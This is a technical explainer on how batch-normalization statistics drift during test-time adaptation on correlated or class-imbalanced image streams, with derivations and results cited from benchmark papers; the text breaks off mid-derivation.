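# Drift of normalization statistics over long and non-i.i.d. test streams

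## Batch normalization and its statistics at test time

Batch normalization is a layer, common in image-recognition networks, that rescales each of the network's internal features using a mean and a variance. The network stores these statistics during training and ordinarily applies them unchanged to test images. Test-time adaptation changes a trained model during use, using only unlabelled test data, and often begins by replacing the stored statistics with estimates from that data. Ten minutes of fog will shift these estimates, as intended, but so will ten minutes in which every image shows a car. The reference statistics are the means and variances that features from the same test conditions would have if classes appeared in their training proportions. Drift is the departure of the statistics in use from this reference as a stream of test data proceeds.

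### The layer and what it stores

A convolutional network passes small filters across an image, and each filter produces a map of numbers that are large wherever its pattern turns up. One such map is a feature channel. Take a batch of $B$ images whose maps have $L$ positions each, and write $x_{b,c,l}$ for the value of channel $c$ in image $b$ at position $l$. Batch normalization turns this value into

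$$\mathrm{BN}(x_{b,c,l}) = \gamma_c \, \frac{x_{b,c,l}-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_c .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are a scale and a shift, together the affine parameters, which the network learns along with its other weights. The mean and variance come from the features themselves:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{BL}\sum_{b,l} x_{b,c,l}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{BL}\sum_{b,l}\left(x_{b,c,l}-\mu_c\right)^2 .$$

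Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the layer in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable as the weights in earlier layers changed. With it, a leading image classifier matched its earlier accuracy in 7% of the training steps.

In training, the layer normalizes each batch by that batch's own mean and variance. Meanwhile it keeps an exponential moving average of both, and when training ends this average stays in the model. These are the source statistics. Ordinary inference uses them and nothing else, so the prediction for one image does not depend on which other images happen to share its batch. (Layer normalization and group normalization compute their statistics within each image and have nothing to store.)

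Normalizing with stored training statistics works as long as test features have roughly the same mean and variance as the training features. Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and fog reduces the contrast of the test images so that it now has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.4. Normalizing with the stored statistics gives the channel mean −0.8 and standard deviation 0.4 before the affine parameters apply, but the later layers were trained when these values were 0 and 1. In general, the normalized channel has mean $(\mu_{\text{test}}-\mu_{\text{source}})/\sigma_{\text{source}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{test}}/\sigma_{\text{source}}$. When these differ from 0 and 1, every later layer works on features that are shifted or rescaled relative to training.

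Two groups measured this mismatch. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, computed the distance between the source statistics and the statistics of corrupted images, averaged it over the layers, and found that it rose with classification error. Within a single type of corruption, a linear fit to that distance predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 percentage points, but a fit from a related corruption could be off by 5 to 15. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recorded activations directly and found that they moved outside their training range. The network's predicted probabilities became worse as the activations moved further outside that range.

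### Three places to take the statistics from

Someone who runs the network on changed images can keep the source statistics. The alternative is to use batch statistics, which come from the current test batch only and vanish with it. Between these lie running statistics, an exponential moving average that passes from one test batch to the next:

$$\mu_t = (1-m)\,\mu_{t-1} + m\,\hat{\mu}_t ,$$

where $\hat{\mu}_t$ is the mean of test batch $t$, and the variance follows the same rule. The momentum $m$ is the weight of the newest batch. If the average starts from the source statistics, $m=0$ keeps them for ever and $m=1$ gives batch statistics. Papers disagree on which weight to name. Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023), in *DELTA*, for instance, put their coefficient on the old value, so that their setting of 0.95 means $m=0.05$.

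BN adapt, the simplest of the adaptive procedures, normalizes each test batch with that batch's own statistics instead of the source statistics and changes nothing else. It takes no gradient step, and Nado and colleagues describe their version as a one-line code change. AdaBN, an earlier method from 2016, also recomputed the statistics, but from the whole new domain. As a safeguard for small batches, Schneider and colleagues treated the source statistics as if they came from $N$ extra samples, so a test batch of $n$ images gets weight $n/(N+n)$ and the source gets the rest. With $N=16$ and $n=8$, two thirds of the estimate still comes from the source. Setting $N=0$ gives plain BN adapt.

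*Tent* (2020), by Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues, adds learning to this. The method measures the uncertainty of a prediction by its entropy, $H=-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads it evenly. For each test batch, the method normalizes with batch statistics, averages the entropy over the batch, and takes a gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower it. The other weights stay fixed. In ResNet-18, a common small network, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are only about 0.02% of the parameters. Because the method uses no labels, the step favors confident predictions whether or not they are right. Wang and colleagues nonetheless claim that entropy, unlike other label-free objectives, needs no limit on how far it is optimized, though much of the later work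 on test-time adaptation consists of such limits.

### What re-estimation gains on shuffled data

Most of the evidence comes from a family of benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built to test everyday damage to images as opposed to worst-case attacks. They took the test images of standard datasets and applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities:

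- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and brightness
- contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C each have 10,000 small images per corruption and severity, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet-C has 50,000 larger images in 1,000 classes. Four additional corruptions are used for tuning.

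Zhao and colleagues ran a ResNeXt-29 network on CIFAR100-C at the highest severity, with the images shuffled and the classes balanced. Source statistics gave an average accuracy of 53.5%. BN adapt raised it to 64.3%, running statistics without a gradient step to 64.8%, and Tent to 68.5%. The averages hide a good deal of variation. These are accuracies for some of the corruptions, from one run with batches of 128 images:

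| Corruption | Source statistics (%) | BN adapt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 25.3 | 66.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.0 | 57.6 |
| Contrast | 44.9 | 69.7 |
| Fog | 49.7 | 58.1 |
| Defocus blur | 70.7 | 72.3 |
| JPEG compression | 58.8 | 58.4 |
| Impulse noise | 60.6 | 56.9 |

BN adapt produces large gains when the source model is failing badly, but it adds little, and sometimes reduces accuracy, when the model is already performing adequately. Zhao and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the clean CIFAR100 test set from 78.9% to 76.1%. Source statistics are about right for clean images, so the 2.8-point drop seems to come from estimating the mean and variance from a single batch.

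Other networks and datasets gave the same picture. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all five severities, Schneider and colleagues raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 39.2% to 50.7% by taking the statistics from all 50,000 images of a corruption, and to 48.6% with batches of just eight images and some weight on the source. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, independently reported a rise from 39.2% to 48.7% and found that some 32 images are enough for a large improvement. Two years later Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, who report error and not accuracy, used a ResNet-18 at the highest severity. On shuffled streams batch statistics cut its error from 42.3% to 21.6% on CIFAR10-C, from 66.6% to 46.6% on CIFAR100-C and from 86.1% to 76.0% on ImageNet-C. (Severity matters when comparing papers. The same ResNet-50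 that scores 39.2% over all severities of ImageNet-C scores 18.0% in *DELTA*, which uses only the worst.)

Re-estimation needs no labels and hardly any computation, and with gains of this size it became the default first step. Schneider and colleagues found an improvement in all 25 of the pre-trained models they took from a standard library, but the gain disappeared for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. For a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, adaptation lowered the mean corruption error from 66.6% to 56.7%. This measure divides a model's error by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages over corruptions. With the Instagram training, the error went from 51.7% to 51.6%, and in a larger version it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also had mixed results with pre-training, and weaker results on natural changes in the data than on artificial corruptions.

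Very small batches are a problem too, even in a well-shuffled stream. When Schneider and colleagues gave the source statistics no weight, they needed about eight images before the test statistics worked better than the source ones. In *DELTA*, Tent's accuracy on shuffled CIFAR100-C fell from 68.7% with batches of 128 to 59.9% with batches of eight, and to 1.6% when images arrived one at a time. The gradient steps in that test still used a larger pool of recent images, so Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the normalization.

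### Kinds of test stream

Every gain above comes from tests on a shuffled stream. Nado and colleagues explicitly assume that test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from one fixed distribution $P(x,y)$ of images $x$ and labels $y$. A camera over a conveyor belt of thoroughly mixed parcels comes close to meeting this assumption.

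In a temporally correlated stream, neighbouring samples tend to share a class, so the distribution depends on time and becomes $P(x,y\mid t)$. Gong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which encounters almost only other cars on the highway and then pedestrians and bicycles downtown. The classes might still balance perfectly over a whole day. In a class-imbalanced stream, some classes are more frequent overall, whatever the order. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, then deployed in a region where the disease is common. The two conditions can occur together, as in video, where an object stays in view for many frames and some objects are more common than others.

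Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, distinguish label shift, where $p(y)$ changes but the appearance of each class does not, from covariate shift, where $p(x)$ changes but the correct label for a given image does not. BN adapt is meant to correct covariate shift, such as fog, but the batch mean changes under either kind of shift. On streams with correlated labels, BN adapt can therefore do worse than the unadapted network.

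The appearance of the images can also vary within a stream. A mixed-domain batch contains several kinds of shift at once, as when an online service receives a foggy picture from one phone and a grainy one from another at the same time. The domain can also change over time, as when a car drives from sunshine into fog and then into the night. According to Maharana and colleagues, the standard test of changing domains runs through the 15 corruptions in a fixed order with abrupt switches, using 10,000 images per corruption for the CIFAR sets and 5,000 for ImageNet-C. In newer tests, the domains blend gradually, last for irregular periods or come back. Some combine changing domains with correlated classes.

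### How experimenters build a correlated stream

The photographs in CIFAR and ImageNet have no natural order, so experimenters must rearrange them to create a correlated stream. The more common method is Dirichlet sampling. The experimenter divides the stream into $J$ consecutive pieces and, for each class, draws $J$ random proportions that sum to one from a Dirichlet distribution. These proportions set the share of that class's images that goes into each piece.

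The concentration $\delta$ controls how uneven the shares are. With $J=10$, as in Zhao and colleagues, the chance that two images of the same class land in the same piece is $(\delta+1)/(10\delta+1)$. That is 18% for $\delta=1$, 25% for $\delta=0.5$ and 55% for $\delta=0.1$, compared with 10% for an even spread. Zhao and colleagues test all three values (they write $\rho$ for $\delta$), while Gong and colleagues use 0.1 by default. The same $\delta$ may not mean the same difficulty in two papers, because the number of pieces matters and protocols differ. In RoTTA's protocol, as Maharana and colleagues describe it, the Dirichlet draw directly sets the class proportions inside each batch.

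Sorting by class is cruder and harsher than Dirichlet sampling. Gong and colleagues sorted ImageNet-C by class because they judged that it had too few images per class for Dirichlet sampling, though Zhao and colleagues did use Dirichlet sampling on it. With 50 images per class and batches of 64, each batch of a sorted stream contains only two or three of the 1,000 classes. To create class imbalance, Zhao and colleagues remove progressively more images from each class, so that the rarest class has, for example, a tenth as many images as the most common.

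A few datasets need no rearranging. Gong and colleagues use consecutive frames from KITTI, a driving dataset, with synthetic rain added, and accelerometer recordings of people's daily activities, some of which, such as sleep, last for hours. Zhao and colleagues collected 49,006 segments from 1,686 YouTube videos, covering 21 object categories, and kept them in the order they occurred.

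## How a running estimate absorbs the recent stream

When a stream delivers one class at a time, averaging normalization statistics over many batches keeps earlier classes in the estimate, so cars seen ten minutes ago still count while pedestrians fill the frame. According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), the common baseline CoTTA uses the statistics of each test batch alone, while AdaContrast and RoTTA update exponential averages. Averaging helps when runs of one class are short compared with the span of the average, but it does not correct an imbalance that lasts for the whole stream. Both facts follow from the update rule, and the figures below that are not attributed to a paper are calculated from that rule, not measured.

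### How fast old batches fade

Substituting the update rule for the running mean into itself gives a weighted sum of every batch so far:

$$\mu_t = (1-m)^t\,\mu_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} m(1-m)^{t-s}\,\hat{\mu}_s .$$

In the running estimate, the newest batch has weight $m$, the one before it $m(1-m)$, and so on back to the starting value $\mu_0$, which is usually the source mean. The last $n$ batches together have weight $1-(1-m)^n$, however long the stream has been running.

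| Momentum $m$ | Weight of last 10 batches | Last 20 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 18% | 63% |

With $m=0.1$ and 64 images per batch, the newest 640 images make up about two thirds of the estimate, even if a million came before them. Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, derive the same weights and count a batch as effective if its weight is more than a tenth of the newest one's. By this definition, 21 batches are effective at $m=0.1$ and 229 at $m=0.01$.

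Recent batches also dominate the running estimate in continual learning, where a network learns a sequence of tasks and tends to forget the early ones. In *Overcoming Recency Bias of Normalization Statistics in Continual Learning*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2023) define a task's "statistical weight" as its share of the running estimate and prove that it decays exponentially. If each task lasts ten batches and $m=0.1$, each task has 0.35 times the weight of the one after it. They also show that the weights are equal if the momentum shrinks as $1/(1+i)$ at batch $i$, which makes the running estimate a plain average of all batches so far. With this momentum, a run of 20 single-class batches after 200 balanced ones would have 9% of the weight, compared with 88% at a constant $m=0.1$.

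A plain average hardly responds to new data late in a stream. Lyu and colleagues warn that it retains outdated statistics, and they cite experiments in *Continual Normalization* (2022) where it did no better than the exponential average. Those networks were still learning, though, so each change of weights made the earlier statistics outdated. A network that only re-estimates its statistics at test time keeps its weights fixed, so an old batch remains useful for as long as the domain stays the same.

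### Class proportions and the reference statistics

Suppose that, under the current test conditions, images of class $k$ give a channel the mean $\mu_k$ and the variance $\sigma_k^2$. If class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, the whole mixture has

$$\mu(\pi)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mu_k, \qquad \sigma^2(\pi)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\sigma_k^2+\left(\mu_k-\mu(\pi)\right)^2\right].$$

The variance depends on the spread within each class and on the distances between the class means and the overall mean. Changing the class proportions therefore changes both the mean and the variance, even if the classes themselves stay the same.

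With the training proportions as $\pi$ and the test conditions' own $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$, these two expressions give the reference statistics.

The closest published formula is in *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Su, Xu and Jia, 2023). It gives every class equal weight, including in the term for the distances between class means, which matches the reference if the training classes were balanced, as they are in CIFAR. *pFedBBN* (2025), a method for personalized models in a federated setting, also averages equally over the classes, to avoid bias toward over-represented ones. Both methods have to sort images into classes by pseudo-label, while only an experimenter with the true labels can compute the reference.

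In a deep network, the features that reach the tenth normalization layer depend on what the first nine did to them, so a consistent reference has to be computed layer by layer, with the earlier layers already using their own reference statistics. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021) describes this procedure for computing the exact statistics of a training set. It requires a lot of computation, which grows as the square of the network's depth.

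### One channel and two classes

If class A has mean +1 and class B has mean −1 in some channel, each with variance 1, then training on equal numbers of both gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. Of that variance, 1 comes from within the classes and 1 from the difference between their means. After normalization, the average A image has the value $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ and the average B image has −0.71, and the later layers learned from these values.

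Now let a long run of A begin, with running statistics that start at the reference and $m=0.1$. (The batches are large enough here for sampling noise not to matter.)

| Batches of A so far | Running mean | Running variance | Average A, normalized | Average B, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.59 | 0.47 | −1.12 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 0.30 | −1.42 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.11 | −1.77 |
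| very many | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

BN adapt keeps nothing from earlier batches, so it reaches the bottom row with the first batch of A. With $m=0.01$, the running mean has reached only 0.10 after ten batches, but after a hundred it is at 0.63 and the damage is about the same as in the third row.

By the end of the run, the average A image has the value 0, which in training was halfway between the classes, so the channel no longer provides evidence for A even though the run contains only A images. The next B image has the value −2, nearly three times as far from zero as the typical values the later layers were trained on. That may be harmless with two classes, since −2 is still on B's side of zero. But a rare third class with a mean of 0.5 would move from 0.35 to −0.5, which is on the wrong side.

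A longer average might smooth out a temporary run of A, but it cannot correct for a permanent imbalance. Suppose that 90% of the stream is A from start to finish. The stream's true mean is then 0.8 and its true variance 1.36, and a perfect estimator would return exactly these values. The training mixture is still the better reference, even though its proportions no longer hold, because the later layers were trained on values centered on that mixture and have not changed since.

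Suppose the later layers label an image A whenever its normalized value is positive, and the values within each class are normally distributed. With the reference statistics, this classifier mislabels 16% of each class. With the stream's own statistics, the cut moves from 0 to 0.8 on the original scale, and the classifier mislabels 42% of A and 38% of the stream overall. When A is nine times as common as B, the best cut is −1.1, which mislabels only 7% of the stream, so normalizing by the stream's true average moves the cut in the wrong direction.

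Su, Xu and Jia draw the same distinction between temporary and lasting imbalance. They say that a single moving average smooths out the bias of individual batches, but becomes biased toward the majority classes when the whole stream is imbalanced, which hurts performance on images of the minority classes.

### The variance between batches

The running variance can be wrong even when the running mean is right. If batches of pure A alternate with batches of pure B and $m=0.1$, the running mean stays within about 0.05 of zero, the correct value. But each batch has variance 1, so the running variance is also 1, while the reference variance is 2. As a result, the normalized means of A and B are about ±1 instead of ±0.71, or 41% too far from zero.

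The missing part is the variance of the batch means. For batches of equal size,

$$\sigma^2 = \text{average variance within batches} + \text{variance of the batch means},$$

and averaging the batch variances leaves out the second term. The batches need not be pure for this to matter. If they alternate between 90% A and 90% B, each has a variance of 1.36, and 0.64 of the total of 2 is missing.

Leaving out the spread between batch means matters little on shuffled data. Wu and Johnson compare two estimators of the variance. The original batch-normalization formula averages the within-batch variances and multiplies by $B/(B-1)$, where $B$ is the batch size. The other pools the means and variances of all the batches, so it includes the spread between batch means. Both are unbiased for independent samples, but the pooled one is less noisy. When each batch contains 64 samples from only source A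 or only source B, the correction factor raises the estimate from 1 to just 1.016, far below the overall variance of 2.

Test-time methods nonetheless use the simpler form. RoTTA, introduced in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023), starts from the source statistics and takes an exponential average of variances. Su, Guo and colleagues average the measure of spread in the same way. Zhao and colleagues average standard deviations, which gives an estimate smaller than or equal to the one from averaging variances. None of these updates includes a between-batch term. The omission probably has little effect on RoTTA, because its statistics come from a small memory of images, kept balanced by pseudo-label, rather than from the raw stream.

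Adding the term back is easy. One can keep a running average of the squares and subtract the square of the running mean, which amounts to

$$\sigma_t^2=(1-m)\,\sigma_{t-1}^2+m\,\hat{\sigma}_t^2+m(1-m)\left(\hat{\mu}_t-\mu_{t-1}\right)^2 .$$

The extra term recovers the spread between A and B if both are still present in the average. It can't help at the end of a very long run of A, when the batch means have stopped differing and B has faded out. It also responds to any change in the batch mean, so a switch from fog to noise would increase the variance too.

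### Sampling noise, class bias and lag

The running mean can miss the reference for several reasons, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Sampling noise is the error that comes from estimating statistics from few images. *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) gives the standard rule that the estimate's variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The effect on accuracy can be small. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reports that, for a model trained on photographs, a fixed procedure using batch statistics reached 59.87% accuracy with batches of 128 and 58.49% with batches of 16.

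Averaging reduces this noise. If the batches are independent, the variance of the running mean is the variance of one batch mean times the sum of the squared weights, which approaches $m/(2-m)$ in the long run. A running mean with $m=0.1$ therefore has the same variance as a plain average of $(2-m)/m=19$ batches, and one with $m=0.01$ has the same variance as a plain average of 199. Nineteen batches of 64 contain 1,216 images, which should be enough, since Wu and Johnson found that 1,000 to 10,000 images are enough for accurate statistics on ImageNet.

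They also found an error that averaging does not remove. If the earlier layers normalize by small batches, they pass on distorted features, and the distortion builds up with depth. For a network trained with normalization batches of two, they computed statistics from 10,000 images split into batches of different sizes. Validation error was 34.4% with batches of two and 32.0% with batches of a hundred.

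The figure of 19 depends on independence, which a correlated stream lacks. Suppose that batch means follow a first-order autoregression, in which each one keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one's deviation from the long-run mean and adds fresh noise. The effective number of batches becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{2-m}{m}\cdot\frac{1-\rho(1-m)}{1+\rho(1-m)} .$$

With $m=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the running mean is as steady as an average of about 7 independent batches. With $\rho=0.9$ the number falls to about 2, so the running mean is hardly steadier than the mean of a single batch. Lowering the momentum to 0.01 while keeping $\rho=0.9$ raises the number to 11, still far below the 199 that independent batches would give.

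Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, prove a parallel result for gradient steps. They assume that the dependence between parts of a stream decays at least as fast as $\varrho^i$, where $i$ is the gap in time. A correlated batch of size $B$ then has the same guarantee on gradient noise as an independent batch of size $B/C_\phi$, with $C_\phi = 1+4\sqrt{\varrho}/(1-\sqrt{\varrho})$. For $\varrho=0.25$, a batch of 64 counts as about 13 independent samples. This is a worst-case bound, so real gradients may be less noisy, and $\varrho$ is not the same quantity as the correlation $\rho$ between batch means. In both results, though, the same amount of data counts for less when the stream is more correlated.

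Class bias is the error caused by the wrong mixture of classes, and it is part of ordinary sampling noise. In the two-class channel, the mean of a shuffled batch of $B$ images has variance $2/B$. If the batch always held exactly half class A and half class B, the variance would be $1/B$, so half of the variance comes from the random draw of classes. Su, Guo and colleagues argue that small batches fail mainly because they lack class diversity. Their formula gives an expected 1.82 different classes in a batch of two images from ten classes, and 9.34 in a batch of 128. Both numbers are too low because the formula treats every possible set of class counts as equally likely. The independent draws they assume would give 1.9 and practically 10. Their general point still holds, since a batch of two can't represent ten classes under either count.

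Larger batches reduce sampling error on a shuffled stream, but they don't help during a run of A, because 10,000 images of A give the same mean of 1 as 64 do. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* notes that grouping arrivals by class "materially" alters batch statistics. Zhao and colleagues found that a correlated stream cut BN adapt's accuracy on CIFAR100-C from 64.3% to 27.3%.

A longer average reduces the effect of runs, provided that the classes balance out in the end. If ten batches of A alternate with ten of B, a running mean with $m=0.1$ keeps swinging between −0.48 and +0.48, while one with $m=0.01$ swings only between −0.05 and +0.05. In the stream that is 90% A throughout, both settle around 0.8, and the smaller momentum only reduces the fluctuation around that wrong value.

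A longer average adapts more slowly. When a domain change moves the reference, a fraction $(1-m)^n$ of the gap between the reference and the running estimate remains after $n$ batches. After ten batches of fog, that is 35% for $m=0.1$ and 90% for $m=0.01$. In the standard CIFAR10-C sequence, each corruption lasts about 156 batches of 64, so at $m=0.01$, 21% of the gap in the running mean would remain when the next corruption begins.

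Wu and Johnson saw the same kind of lag during training, where the features move because the weights do. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with very large batches and a running average equivalent to $m=0.1$. At epoch 30, with the weights still changing fast, the validation error was 52.8% with the running statistics and 39.4% with statistics recomputed from at least a thousand images. By epoch 100, the errors were 24.0% and about 23.7%. Test-time methods that take gradient steps reintroduce this lag, because their updates shift the features that the running statistics describe.

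Maharana and colleagues point out that the usual momentum is fixed regardless of the distribution. Choosing it better is hard from the mean alone. In the two-class channel, fog that raises every value by 1 gives a balanced batch a mean of 1, the same as a batch of only A in clear weather. The running mean should change in response to the fog but not the run of A, yet its update is identical in both cases. The batch variances differ here, 2 in the fog and 1 in the run, but fog that also lowered the contrast could remove that difference.

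## Batches dominated by a few classes

When most images in a batch share a class, BN adapt can lower accuracy more than the corruption it is meant to correct. Gong et al. (2022) and Zhao et al. (2023) measured this loss by running a network on the same images in shuffled and correlated order. In the results below, only the statistics change, with no gradient step.

### What the batch average removes

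Suppose that a channel's value for image $i$ is a sum of three parts,

$$x_i = s + c_{y_i} + e_i ,$$

where $s$ is the effect of the test conditions, $c_{y_i}$ is the contribution of the image's class, and $e_i$ is everything peculiar to that image. Subtracting the batch mean gives

$$x_i-\hat\mu = (c_{y_i}-\bar c) + (e_i-\bar e),$$

with bars for averages over the batch. The fog, $s$, is gone. In a large shuffled batch $\bar c$ is close to the average over all classes, which training batches subtracted too, so the class evidence survives. In a batch of nothing but cars, $\bar c$ equals $c_{\text{car}}$ and the class term is zero for every image.

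Gong and colleagues explain that averaging across a batch should cancel variation between images that is unrelated to class. In a correlated batch, the average still contains class information, so normalizing removes "contents" along with "styles". They call this "over-whitening", and it is the same effect that moved the average A image to zero in the two-class example. They support the explanation with error rates but do not directly measure the class information in the averages.

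Subtracting each channel's mean still leaves some evidence of the class, because the class also affects where in the image a pattern appears and which channels are active together. This may be why accuracy on correlated streams, though poor, stays well above chance.

### The same images in a different order

Gong and colleagues ran their ResNet-18 on batches of 64, with $\delta=0.1$ for the CIFAR sets, and averaged the results over three runs. They also tested on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 corruptions. The table gives classification errors, and its last column is for ONDA, an earlier method that keeps running statistics and takes no gradient step.

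| Dataset | Source statistics (%) | BN adapt, shuffled (%) | BN adapt, correlated (%) | ONDA, correlated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 42.3 | 21.6 | 73.4 | 63.6 |
| CIFAR100-C | 66.6 | 46.6 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| ImageNet-C (sorted by class) | 86.1 | 76.0 | 96.9 | 89.0 |
| MNIST-C | 16.1 | 5.3 | 72.8 | 56.1 |

The source column applies to both shuffled and correlated streams. On CIFAR10-C, BN adapt halves the error on the shuffled stream but raises it by 31 points on the correlated one. The digits are an even clearer case because the unadapted network already classifies five out of six correctly.

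On CIFAR100-C the correlated stream appears almost harmless, with BN adapt still 1.6 points better than the unadapted network. The likely reason is that each corruption has only 100 images of every CIFAR100 class, compared with 1,000 of every CIFAR10 class, so runs of a single class are shorter and a batch of 64 is more likely to include several classes. ONDA's results are consistent with this explanation, since its average removes nearly all of the damage on CIFAR100-C but leaves most of it on CIFAR10-C.

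The CIFAR100-C average also includes large effects in both directions. On the correlated stream, BN adapt lowered the error from 88.1% to 73.9% for Gaussian noise and from 81.4% to 57.6% for contrast, but raised it from 33.0% to 55.6% for brightness and from 53.8% to 65.3% for snow. BN adapt still corrected the corruption in all four cases, but there was little to correct for brightness.

On CIFAR10-C, the class skew nearly removes the differences in error between corruptions. Without adaptation, the error ranges from 8.5% for brightness to 75.3% for impulse noise. With BN adapt on the correlated stream, it ranges only from 68.7% to 78.9% for the same two corruptions, and the increase is due to the order in which the images arrive.

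In a comparison by Zhao and colleagues on CIFAR100-C, correlation in the test stream cut BN adapt's accuracy from 64.3% to 27.3%, below the unadapted network's 53.5%. Their plots show that single-batch statistics fluctuated "dramatically" and were inaccurate in most batches, more so in the correlated stream. A running average was steadier and closer to the statistics of the whole test set, and using it raised accuracy on the correlated stream to 63.5%.

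In their results, BN adapt's accuracy on the correlated stream is 0.40 to 0.43 times its accuracy on the shuffled one for each of the 15 corruptions, from glass blur (23.2% against 58.0%) to motion blur (29.9% against 70.3%). Averages from Gong and colleagues give a ratio of 0.34 on CIFAR10-C and 0.66 on CIFAR100-C, and there too the ratio varies little between corruptions. The class skew seems to reduce BN adapt's accuracy by a proportion that depends on the stream and not on the corruption.

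If so, BN adapt is worth using on a correlated stream only where the unadapted network is very inaccurate. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, BN adapt raised accuracy for one corruption, pixelation, from 25.3% with source statistics to 27.8%.

### Stronger correlation and larger batches

Gong and colleagues varied $\delta$ on CIFAR10-C and found that the error of most existing methods rose as $\delta$ fell and images of the same class moved closer together. They then tried six batch sizes. Larger batches partly offset the increase in error, because a longer stretch of the stream is more likely to include a balanced set of classes. They also add delay, since the first image in a batch has to wait for the last.

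Zhao and colleagues give accuracies for BN adapt at several values of $\delta$, with batches of 200 on CIFAR100-C and 64 on ImageNet-C:

| Stream | CIFAR100-C (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 64.6 | 31.5 |
| $\delta=1$ | 53.0 | 21.8 |
| $\delta=0.5$ | 49.0 | 19.2 |
| $\delta=0.1$ | 35.2 | 12.1 |
| $\delta=0.01$ | – | 6.8 |
| Source statistics, any order | 53.5 | 18.0 |

On CIFAR100-C, even the mildest correlation cancels all the benefit of re-estimation. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted network is much weaker, and BN adapt still outperforms it at $\delta=0.5$. The fall to 27.3% quoted above is steeper than any in the CIFAR100-C column. Zhao and colleagues do not state $\delta$ for that comparison, and its detailed results come from batches of 128, so smaller batches could account for some of the difference.

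Judging from the ImageNet-C results, images of one class probably also sit next to each other within the pieces of the stream. With $\delta=0.1$ and ten pieces, each piece has a mixture about as varied as 180 equally common classes. Batches of 64 drawn at random from such a piece would be nearly as diverse as batches from a fully shuffled stream, and the reported accuracy drop of almost two thirds would be unlikely. An image shares its piece with about 27 others of its class on average, so if these are adjacent, a batch of 64 covers only a few classes. Rebuilding the stream with the images shuffled within each piece should therefore give much milder results at the same $\delta$.

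Correlation does not necessarily hurt a method that leaves the normalization unchanged. LAME, for example, changes only the output probabilities, using similarities between the images in a batch. On CIFAR10-C, Gong and colleagues measured its error at 44.1% on the shuffled stream and 36.2% on the correlated one, compared with 42.3% for the unadapted network. If neighbouring images tend to share a class, each provides evidence about the others, which BN adapt removes when it subtracts the batch mean.

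### Order and overall imbalance

To separate the order of a stream from its overall class proportions, Zhao and colleagues define four types of stream. Samples arrive independently or dependently, and the classes are balanced or imbalanced overall. These are BN adapt's accuracies, with $\delta=0.5$ for the dependent streams and, for the imbalanced ones, a rarest class with a tenth as many images as the most common:

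| Stream | CIFAR100-C (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, balanced | 64.6 | 31.5 |
| Independent, imbalanced | 64.3 | 31.5 |
| Dependent, balanced | 49.0 | 19.2 |
| Dependent, imbalanced | 49.8 | 20.0 |

The order of the test images causes practically all of the accuracy loss. A more extreme imbalance, in which the rarest ImageNet-C class had a thousandth as many images as the most common, lowered accuracy only to 31.1%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that imbalance has relatively little effect on the normalization statistics. They add that dependence and imbalance together can be harder than either alone, but for BN adapt the combination was slightly easier than dependence alone.

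These accuracies are averages over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the two-class example, lasting imbalance shifted the decision in favor of the rare class. With a similar shift here, gains on rare classes could offset losses on common ones in the class average, while accuracy over all images would fall.

The number of classes matters more, as a short calculation shows. Let $\eta^2$ be the share of a channel's variance that comes from differences between class means, when $K$ classes are equally common. If a batch has class shares $\pi_k$, and it is a matter of chance which classes have high means in a given channel, then the batch mean typically misses the reference by

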